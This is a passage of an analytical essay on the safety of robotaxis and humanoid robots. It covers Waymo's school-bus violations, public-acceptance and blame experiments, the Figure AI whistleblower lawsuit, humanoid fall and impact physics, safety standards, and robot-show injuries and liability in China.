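When an Austin television station asked about the violations, Waymo answered that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road-safety offices, argued more generally that these cars should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by one viral video, Smart Cities Dive reported.

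Waymo's low crash rate is a good argument against banning robotaxis over a single bad incident, but a poor one for leaving a known fault in place. An airline with an excellent safety record still has to ground its planes when it finds a cracked part. A city can use the average crash rate to judge whether it is better off with Waymo's cars than without them, but nobody in Austin had to choose between keeping the cars as they were and removing them. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses until they could handle them, and still kept its low crash rate.

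Waymo has restricted when or where its cars drive in response to other faults. In 2026 it recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water on fast roads, and NHTSA records that it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a remedy. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones. Koopman argues that Waymo should have done the same when its cars were passing stopped school buses.

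The complete stop the district demanded, however, might have hurt more people than it protected. It covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, and many of Waymo's passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead. By Waymo's figures for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars 0.52, so every million miles driven by people instead of Waymo would mean about 2.7 more injury crashes. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding bus routes at pick-up times or treating every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off. These would have removed most of the danger while keeping most of the service.

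No car hit a child during the 24 violations in Austin, as Waymo's defenders also point out, but 24 is too few to show that passing a stopped school bus is safe. Under the rule that gave 275 million miles, 24 passes without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 3 ÷ 24, or one in eight. The real risk is surely far lower, because the cars can still detect pedestrians while passing.

A fairer defence is that people pass stopped school buses too, as five did on Oltorf Street. Austin's school police told reporters that they had issued more than 7,000 tickets, and that about 98% of the people ticketed did not get another in the same semester. Koopman takes this to show that people learn from a ticket and Waymo did not. The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koopman estimates that only about 1% of local drivers were caught at all, so nearly every ticketed driver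 would have avoided a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first.

Koopman's other comparison holds up better. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, compared with about one for every 100 human drivers. But robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road. NHTSA's figures for October 2025 imply that each car drove about 1,000 miles a week, compared with perhaps 220 for a typical American car. Adjusted for mileage, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses two or three times as often as people did. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores the time of day and how many buses each car met, but it suggests that a fleet with an 82% improvement in injury crashes can still be worse than people at one particular thing.

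Waymo's long record could not have revealed this fault, because the software that caused it was only a few weeks old. Nobody at Waymo decided that its cars should pass school buses. Engineers changed how the software made predictions, and an older feature meant to help buses then did the opposite of what they intended. The first few incidents therefore come fairly close to Matthias's responsibility gap, although better testing around school buses might have caught the problem. Once Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, the company could have kept its cars away from school buses at any time, so it is responsible for the risk it chose to keep taking.

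## Experiments on how safe people want robots to be and whom they blame

Waymo reports that human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars do. Yet in November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, making them the most wary of the eight nationalities. Psychologists have tried to measure how safe such a machine must be before people accept it, and whom people blame when it fails. In most of their experiments, people imagine a machine rather than encounter a real one.

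### Four to five times as safe

The best-known figure is that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) calculated it from the answers of 499 people in China, and *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. No respondent in either survey gave that number directly.

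The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consider either human drivers or self-driving cars. Participants then rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The share of people who accepted a risk fell along a smooth curve as the risk grew. The researchers could compare the two groups' curves to estimate what death rate a given share of each group would accept.

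| Road deaths per million people per year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 85 | 188 |
| Rate that half would accept from human drivers | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |

At this halfway point, people wanted self-driving cars to be 4.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.2 times as safe in China. The averages over a range of acceptance levels were 5.5 and 4.7. People demanded less for injuries (4.0 and 2.4) and for property damage (3.5 in both countries).

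The table also shows why such answers should be treated with caution. Korean roads killed people at more than eight times the rate that half the participants would accept from human drivers, and Chinese roads at about 90 times that rate, yet most participants presumably used those roads every week. The ratio is probably more reliable than the rates, because whatever makes people understate the risks they tolerate should affect both groups.

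Liu and colleagues also tested the figure more directly by asking 120 young Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale, these participants rated the risk of the trip about as acceptable (4.61) as an earlier group had rated the risk with an average human driver (4.62). This result supports the figure less than it seems to, because a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored just half a point lower than the human one. The researchers also did not test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might also have closed the gap.

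Americans make similarly high demands. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,745 people. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer crashes than the average driver. In a later experiment, 1,925 participants wanted, on average, a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human ride-share driver to be safer than only 68%.

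Both teams replicated their main results, but they collected their answers before most people could ride in a driverless car. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (2026), which reviews this research, still accepts that being as safe as human drivers is not enough for the public. But it notes that researchers usually ask how risky people find driverless cars and seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them. Someone who often sees drunk or distracted driving might accept a less safe driverless car.

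### Why people ask more of a machine

One proposed cause is that people overrate their own driving. In another representative survey by Shariff and colleagues, the typical American claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median. To someone who believes this, a car slightly safer than average seems less safe than driving themselves. People who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer self-driving cars.

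But this belief is probably not the main cause. Shariff and colleagues told half of their 1,925 participants that most people wrongly think they are better than average. These participants ranked themselves lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and they demanded less of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly.

Shariff and colleagues also point to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person. The term describes the pattern more than it explains it. Liu and colleagues looked for the causes of this reluctance by asking 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi with average safety, driven by either a person or a computer. On a ten-point scale, students rated their trust in the computer about one point lower and their fear of the ride two to three points higher.

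The type of driver accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and between 21% and 34% of the variation in fear, but only 2% of the variation in how acceptable students found the risk. Lower trust statistically explained why they found the risk less acceptable, whereas fear better explained why they did not want to ride. The researchers measured trust but did not change it, so they cannot be sure that lower trust was the cause.

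People may also react more strongly when something meant to protect them does harm. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People may react the same way when a self-driving car promoted as a lifesaver kills someone. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The death in Tempe occurred between those two polls, but two polls are not enough to tell how much of the rise it caused.

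### Blaming a machine that cannot pay

People sometimes blame the machine itself, although courts cannot order it to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated whom people blame when they can no longer blame the machine. Their experiment concerns generative AI (which produces text, images or speech) rather than robots.

The researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without the AI.

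Of the 190 people who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. When they had to reassign it, they often gave part of it to someone other than the company. One participant's answers show how this can hurt a victim:

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
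| If every share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Actual second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault, compensation for a $100,000 loss would fall from $90,000 to $75,000. The company would also bear less of the fault, even though it had deployed the AI.

How often this happens depends on what counts as fair. If the company should take over the AI's whole share, the victim or the user got too much blame in 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. If every share should grow in proportion, they got too much in 27%. The lower figure is more convincing evidence of unfairness, because American courts usually divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay among the others in proportion to their fault. Even that figure may include some ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

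Jurors who blame a robot would also have to assign its share of the blame to someone else. In the invented supermarket case, some of it could fall on the woman for stepping out of the doorway. Any juror in the Key Largo case who blamed Autopilot would have had to divide that blame between McGee and Tesla. The experiment's percentages are less likely to hold for jurors. Its users gave instructions to software, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi does almost nothing that a juror could blame. People may also react differently to a collision than to a leaked manuscript.

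Nguyen and colleagues also told participants about rules under which a small change in fault, if it crosses a threshold, can eliminate a victim's compensation or make one defendant pay for everything. Participants rarely moved their answers across a threshold. Those who did gave reasons that did not mention the rule or the money.

### The driver or the car

Earlier research suggested that people are lenient towards machines. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for mistakes in cars that a person and a computer drove together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the computer less than the person. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about faults in such cars. The Key Largo verdict, which put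 two-thirds of the fault on the driver, fits this pattern, but McGee's driving was bad enough to explain the verdict too.

Later studies found a different result when the person and the computer were not sharing a car. In a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, participants blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in difficult situations. This is consistent with the earlier result, because people may judge a computer harshly when it drives alone but blame a human who was there and could have stepped in. If so, companies would have a stronger financial reason to keep a person in the driver's seat.

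Blame also depends on how much the machine decides for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The ratings hardly changed further when the AI also chose the goal.

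People seem to blame robots in a similar way. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the person working with it. They blamed a non-autonomous robot only about as much as the surroundings.

Carro and Lagnado also found that when the AI's developer was mentioned, people saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI as less of one. So people's judgements depend partly on who is mentioned. Someone who hears only about Rafaela Vasquez and a self-driving car may blame her more than someone who also hears how Uber's managers staffed the tests. News reports and criminal charges that name only the operator may help create a moral crumple zone.

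### Does human control make people more willing?

Caregivers have good reason to care about control because some of their robots will handle frail patients. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs or help people walk. They gave the robots average overall ratings between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 7, but their intention to use one scored much lower, between 3.5 and 4.9.

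In their written answers, caregivers worried about malfunctions and loss of control, particularly when a robot handles a patient. One was afraid of a robot "hurting, dropping someone, or malfunctioning". The caregivers wanted staff to be able to step in, but another pointed out that watching the robot lift a patient would take the time it was supposed to save. Oversight may make a robot more acceptable to staff but less useful to the hospital, which would then have a reason to cut back on oversight.

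These answers show that caregivers want human control, but they don't show whether caregivers would use the robots more if they had it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey came closer to testing this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), although with forecasting software. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. If people feel the same way about robots, a small amount of control could make them much more willing to accept robots, even if it was too little to prevent harm. For example, a stop button might reassure a robotaxi passenger even if the passenger wouldn't see a pedestrian in time to press it.

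Surveys also suggest that people like to have a human nearby. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with staff on board. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes a 2016 survey in which 94.5% of 618 Americans wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, even in a completely self-driving car. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars in their city only with a human driver behind the wheel. Uber's car in Tempe also had a human behind the wheel, but people who see someone in the seat can't tell whether that person is watching the road.

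In a 2015 driving-simulator experiment by Jeamin Koo and colleagues, a car announced its automatic braking. Drivers preferred hearing the reason ("Obstacle ahead") to hearing only the action ("The car is braking"), and they drove better with it. They drove most safely when they heard both, but this also gave them more negative feelings. A company that chose its messages by asking customers what they liked might therefore not choose the safest ones.

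Stedtler and Leventi cite research in which people preferred robots that blamed themselves for a mistake over robots that blamed a person or the team. Such apologies need even more caution, because they could restore trust without anyone fixing the fault and might draw attention away from the company.

None of these experiments varied whether a person or company would be held accountable for the harm, so they do not test Burton and colleagues' prediction that public trust depends on such accountability. The caregivers raised the issue themselves. One imagined a robot delivering the wrong drugs and asked, "Who takes the blame?"

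### What riders know that others do not

*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed between February and May had recently used a driverless ride service, even though such services are available there. Most residents doubted that the services were safe. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports that Americans nationwide may be growing more open to self-driving cars, though many are not ready to let the car do all the driving.

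Surveys like these can't easily show whether riding in a self-driving car changes people's minds. Only about 64 of the 1,280 respondents (5%) had ridden in one, so any percentage for them would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Riders also chose to get in, so they probably trusted the cars more to begin with. A better test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and question everyone afterwards.

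Riding in autonomous cars could well change how people feel about them. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries, warns that acceptance of Level 3 cars may change substantially once drivers have used them. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon relax and may then trust the car too much.

However, a pleasant ride is very weak evidence of safety. Over a hundred five-mile trips, the chance of an injury crash is about 0.2% at the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, and about 0.03% at Waymo's own rate. Passengers will almost certainly arrive unhurt every time in either case, so they learn whether the car brakes smoothly and stops in the right place, but almost nothing about whether it is safer than a human driver.

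### Liking a robotaxi, riding in one and allowing it

Surveys about "acceptance" can measure different things. During 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo got worse while more of them considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. A person can dislike a company and still take its taxi if it is cheap and arrives quickly. It may also be that people who would never ride became more hostile while others grew curious. The caregivers show the opposite pattern, since they approved of robots they did not expect to use. Some of them may work in places with no plans to buy one.

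Political consent is a separate question, because a permit for self-driving cars also affects people who never ride in them. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to treat acceptance of these cars as a matter of public governance and not only of personal choice. People may also oppose a permit for reasons other than safety. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about the cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

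Someone could therefore think robotaxis are safe and ride in them, but still vote to keep them out of the city to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and better crash statistics would not change that vote.

### Is an accepted risk an acceptable one?

Whether people tolerate a risk does not determine whether it is right to expose them to it. McGee kept using Autopilot through 23 lockouts, but his willingness did not make doing so safe for the couple beside the road.

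People may also reject a machine that would save lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Liu and colleagues object that such cars would still cause many crashes, and that a public backlash could delay the technology. But they admit that demanding cars four to five times as safe could also lead to many deaths. They conclude that the level of acceptable risk is "a political matter". It is reasonable to let the public decide, although voters can still make a bad choice.

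Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more demanding test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A pedestrian may benefit from robotaxis if they are less likely to hit her than human drivers are. The benefit of the supermarket's delivery robot to the woman in the doorway is less clear, unless she shops there or the robot replaces a more dangerous van.

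Public acceptance is still some evidence that a risk is acceptable, because people know things about their own lives that engineers do not. A caregiver who has lifted hundreds of patients may see dangers that a robot's designer missed. The evidence is stronger when people have honest information, which Cruise did not give, and when they can refuse without losing much. Acceptance by the people who might get hurt is the strongest evidence.

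Researchers and companies often leave out bystanders. Shariff and colleagues asked people about taking a ride, and Liu and colleagues, in their taxi experiments, asked people to imagine themselves as passengers rather than as pedestrians in front of the car. Stedtler and Leventi cite observations that construction workers and passers-by often had to accommodate delivery robots in public places. Robots on the pavement create work as well as risk for bystanders, who are usually not asked beforehand.

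Asking pedestrians and cyclists would not necessarily produce more opposition to self-driving cars. In a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, cited in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor*, they viewed these cars more favourably than drivers did, perhaps because the cars that hit them now have human drivers.

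## Humanoid robots working near people

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the Californian company on 21 November 2025 for firing him. Figure makes humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape so that they can work in factories and homes built for people. Gruendel says the company fired him days after he warned its executives that their robot could fracture a skull. Figure denies his allegations.

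A humanoid robot may share a kitchen or a workbench with people all day, whereas a robotaxi stays on the road. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a forecast that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

### What Gruendel alleges

Both sides agree that Figure dismissed Gruendel. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) confirms that he filed his complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Nearly all the other details come from the complaint, which no court appears to have tested.

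Gruendel joined Figure in autumn 2024 and alleges that he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessments. He says the company showed investors a thorough safety plan, then cut it back. In July 2025 he tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He reported a force twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He says he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robot could cause "severe permanent injury", and got no reply.

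He also describes two near misses. In one, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a gash a quarter-inch (6 mm) deep in its steel door. In the other, a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would disprove his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the reason Figure gave him at the time was a "change in business direction". He also says it had praised his work and raised his pay by $10,000 about five weeks before it fired him on 2 September. If documents confirm this, Figure's claim of poor performance will be harder to believe. But Figure can point to his LinkedIn post of 30 June, which praised its "safety-forward approach", although it was mainly about the battery.

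The lawsuit appears to have had no ruling or settlement by early December 2026, when Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock, still mentioned it. Figure has meanwhile replaced the Figure 02, the robot at issue. In September 2026 it melted down most of its Figure 02s to protect its designs, so a court may have to rely on test records and any robots the company kept.

### Why switching a humanoid off can hurt someone

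When a factory arm loses power, brakes usually hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid has a small base and a high center of gravity, so it stays upright only by constantly measuring its lean and correcting it with its motors. If someone cuts the power, it may buckle at the knees or topple over.

Suppose a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. If it falls without bending, its lean roughly multiplies by 2.7 every √(0.9 ÷ 9.8) = 0.3 seconds, so one degree becomes thirty in about 1.2 seconds. A person standing beside it would have little time to move. Its centre of mass drops about 0.8 metres in the fall, releasing 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 470 joules, almost four times the energy of the delivery robot that broke the woman's hip in the invented example.

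Zhu Haifeng, a specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD, said in November 2026 that many humanoid robots have no emergency stop button because the robot may fall when it stops, and because a person who rushes over to press the button is running towards the danger (胡, 2026, *机器人出事故谁担责？*). With a wireless button, nobody would have to approach the robot, but it could still fall.

Gruendel alleges that Figure at first supported his effort to add an emergency stop to protect its employees, then largely abandoned the effort. If Zhu is right, a missing button does not by itself prove that a company was careless, but the company needs another way to stop the robot.

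The international standard for machines' electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled stop first. A humanoid could use the second option to lower itself toward the floor before it loses power.

| Response | Where the robot ends up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power immediately | On the floor, wherever it falls | May land on someone |
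| Stand still with power on | Upright | Relies on software and motors that may be faulty |
| Kneel, then cut power | Low, with little further to fall | Takes time and needs working legs |
| Sit or lie down, then cut power | On the floor, under control | Takes longer and needs clear space |
| Hang from an overhead line | Upright without power | Practical only in a laboratory or fixed workspace |
| Stand on a wide, heavy wheeled base | Upright without power | Cannot climb stairs |

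Kneeling is probably the best general way to stop a legged robot, but it is too slow if the robot is already hitting someone. The arms could go limp at once while the legs lower the body, unless the robot is holding a patient or a pan of boiling water. If the fault is in the balance system, the controlled stops may all fail. Only the overhead line and the wheeled base keep the robot upright without relying on its software, and of these two, only the wheeled base suits a home.

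### How hard may a robot hit a person?

ISO/TS 15066, a specification ISO published in 2016, limits how hard a robot arm may hit or press a person working beside it. ISO has since moved this material into ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. The limits draw on experiments that measured when pressure on different parts of the body begins to hurt. For most parts, the limits allow a brief blow to be twice as hard as a sustained squeeze.

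| Part of the body | Sustained force | Brief force | Sustained pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value given | 110 N/cm² |
| Forehead | 130 N | No value given | 130 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² at the breastbone |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |

ISO gives no figure for a brief blow to the head because designers are supposed to prevent one wherever they reasonably can.

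The average force of an impact equals the kinetic energy of the moving part divided by the distance over which it stops, or F = mv² ÷ 2d. Suppose a robot's arm acts like a 4-kilogram mass, moves at 2 metres per second and hits someone in the chest. If it stops within 1 centimetre, the average force is 4 × 2² ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 800 newtons, nearly three times the limit. At half the speed, it would be 200 newtons. At the original speed, padding that increased the stopping distance to 5 centimetres would reduce the force to 160 newtons. The peak force is higher than the average, so a designer would need to leave some margin.

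The contact area matters too. A force of 160 newtons through a fingertip of half a square centimetre produces a pressure of 320 newtons per square centimetre, above the 240 allowed for a brief blow to the breastbone. The same force through a padded forearm touching 20 square centimetres produces a pressure of only 8 newtons per square centimetre.

Gruendel's numbers are harder to judge, because the published accounts do not give the force in newtons or the part of the body he meant. If he took ISO's forehead limit as the threshold of pain, twenty times that would be 2,600 newtons. In *Impact Tolerance of the Skull and Face* (1968), Alan Nahum and colleagues used tests on cadavers to suggest tolerances of about 2,000 newtons for the side of the skull and 4,000 for the forehead. By those figures, a force of 2,600 newtons could fracture the side of a skull, but it is less than twice the force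 needed. His claim might still be right if he used other thresholds or measured a higher force. Even 2,600 newtons would be far too much for a robot standing next to people.

It is harder to protect people from a robot's fall than from its punch. Even if a person absorbed only a quarter of the 470 joules, keeping the force on the chest below 280 newtons would require a stopping distance of 42 centimetres, which is more padding than any humanoid has. A lighter robot would help, and 1X's Neo, a humanoid for homes, weighs about 30 kilograms. But a light robot may be unable to lift a patient or a heavy box.

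### What the standards leave out

These limits assume adult workers in a workplace. A small child's head is about level with an adult-sized robot's hand or raised foot, and nobody tested the limits on children. The industrial standards also largely assume that a robot stays in place when it loses power.

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. The project became public in 2025, but ISO does not appear to have published the standard by early December 2026. Robotics & Automation News reported that month that international safety standards for humanoids were still in development. ISO 25785-1 will cover only industrial robots, although Figure and several competitors want to sell humanoids for homes. An older standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, but it dates from 2014, before companies were trying to sell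 general-purpose humanoids.

China has national standards for general robot safety and for household service robots. In August 2026, its industry ministry asked for comments on a plan for a full set of humanoid standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

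Without a specific standard, a company can still assess the risks itself, but customers and courts have less to judge the company against. A manufacturer sued over a robot's fall could say that it broke no rule about falling because none existed.

### Clever on average, unsafe in the worst case

Many new humanoids run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that learns from recorded examples how to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing rules for robots do not suit machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning, because such machines are hard to test for safety with the usual methods.

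An engineer can often work out the fastest movement a simple program will ever command. This is much harder with a neural network, because there are too many possible camera images to check and a tiny change in the image may change the movement. Engineers therefore test a sample. If a robot makes a million arm movements without a dangerous one, the formula that gave Waymo's 275 million miles rules out a rate of more than about three dangerous movements per million. But 10,000 such robots, each making 1,000 movements a day, would make ten million movements a day, so they could still make up to about 30 dangerous ones daily.

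Even that calculation assumes that people's homes resemble the test. Perlo and colleagues describe a "reality gap", in which software that works in simulation fails in the physical world. Daniele Pucci, the head of the Italian humanoid company Generative Bionics, similarly distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". The distinction is sound, though he has a commercial interest in it because his company sells a robot with a touch-sensitive skin and separate safety controls.

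One answer is to leave the neural network unproven and put a simpler program between it and the motors to enforce limits while the robot runs. In a method called a control barrier function, the permitted speed towards a person falls as the robot gets closer. For example, the limit might be 2 × (d − 0.5) metres per second, where d is the distance in metres. The robot could then approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.75 metres, and not at all from 0.5 metres.

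Engineers can prove that such a program keeps the robot half a metre from a person who stands still, whatever the neural network outputs. The limit would hold even if someone manipulated the network into directing the robot to hit a person, an attack that Perlo and colleagues count among the real risks. But the proof depends on sensors that measure the distance correctly and motors that respond as expected. If the camera misses a child behind a sofa, the program calculates a safe speed as if the room were empty.

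Limits on speed, force and distance also cannot prevent every kind of harm. A robot can put a glass on a sloping table slowly and gently, and the glass will still fall. A humanoid that stumbles may need to move an arm or leg very fast to keep its balance, so a strict speed limit meant to stop it from hitting someone might make it fall. A rule that keeps robots half a metre from people would also prevent them from helping anyone out of bed.

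### Children hurt at robot shows

The documented injuries from 2025 and 2026 are less dramatic than those Gruendel warned about. Several happened in China, where companies rent out robots to perform for crowds. At least two involved humanoids. The table also includes a robot dog and an older delivery robot case, the latter because it led to a court ruling.

| Date and place | What happened | Outcome |
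|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Chaozhou | A restaurant's delivery robot hit a running child, aged three, and cut the child's brow | Court made the restaurant pay 50% of the loss |
| November 2025, Xiangyang | A humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the lip at a science museum | Settlement after more than nine months |
| March 2026, Linyi | A humanoid's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine in a shopping centre | Rental company paid for his treatment and nutrition |
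| June 2026, Wuhan | A robot dog ran into a two-year-old girl outside a shop | No outcome reported |

In Linyi, staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to stay back, but the boy crossed it. A worker in the rental business told 法治日报 (*机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*, 2026) that the robot could not stop its routine in time once it had received the command. Although staff were present, they therefore had almost no control over the kick. In Xiangyang, the operator misjudged the safe distance.

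Injuries at robot shows might have been preventable without better equipment. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, 胡 (2026) quotes an engineer, Zhou Di, who said that performers often leave a robot's force and range of movement unrestricted to make the show more impressive. Operators need no licence, and one former operator said that a quick learner could master the controls in an hour or two. Zhou recommended compulsory force limits, and solid barriers when robots perform kicks. Solid barriers protect people much better than tape, which a child can duck under.

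### How Chinese lawyers divide the liability

*孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) quotes Zheng Fei, a law professor in Beijing, as saying that a robot cannot be "the end point of responsibility". A victim has to find a person or company to sue, and several may be involved.

- The maker or seller is liable if a defect caused the injury. Luo Sikai, a lawyer in Fujian, thinks that the robot's brand owes nothing without evidence of a defect.
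- A software supplier is harder to place. If its code made the product defective, the victim can still claim from the maker or seller, who would then have to pursue the supplier. Zhu, the TÜV SÜD specialist, warned that defects are difficult to trace when several companies built the robot.
- The company operating the robot is liable for its employees' carelessness. This is often the rental company, which supplies staff along with the robot.
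- The venue must take reasonable care of its visitors. If another party did the harm, a careless venue has a secondary liability, and Luo says it can recover what it pays from the party directly at fault.
- A customer or other user who misuses the robot can be directly liable. In Wuhan, the girl's family said another child was controlling the robot dog, so that child's parents might have to answer for it.

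In Chaozhou, the restaurant said its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it took enough care, but also blamed the child's guardians for poor supervision, so the restaurant paid half. A restaurant can fairly expect adults to watch a three-year-old near a robot, but it should also expect children to run when it sends a robot among diners.

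The rental company's payment in the Linyi case did not settle whether the robot's maker was responsible. A robot that cannot stop a kick when its operator tells it to might be defective, in which case the maker should arguably pay. Renters have reason to check for such a defect, because otherwise they pay for a fault that only the maker can fix. Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, similarly said at the conference where Zhu spoke that responsibility must not simply fall on whoever is closest to the robot, which would make that person a moral crumple zone.

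Proof is the main obstacle for victims. After a car crash in China, the police issue a report that divides responsibility, but Luo notes that robot accidents usually have no such neutral investigator. The company also holds the robot's logs. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that confirms that makers and sellers are liable for defective AI products. 方 reports that the opinion also lets parties ask the court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves. This should help a family that has only a video of the accident, if the robot kept useful records.

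Some companies now sell insurance against injuries to bystanders. This insurance could pay victims faster, but insurers have few past claims to base prices on. An employee of one insurer told 胡 that her company still negotiates most of these policies individually.

### What an ignored warning changes

A company can disagree with its safety engineer without acting wrongly, because engineers sometimes overestimate a danger and managers have to weigh their warnings against other evidence. The moral question is whether somebody competent considered the warning and had a good reason to reject it. A manager who ignores a specific, credible warning can no longer claim ignorance, and so largely meets the knowledge condition for moral responsibility. Managers usually have control too, because they can keep people away from the robot or delay its sale.

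If Gruendel's account is true, there is little sign of a responsibility gap at Figure. Executives who know how hard the robot can hit can put up a barrier, even if nobody can predict exactly when its neural network will cause it to hit someone. The criticism would be much weaker if Figure investigated the danger and found his measurements wrong.

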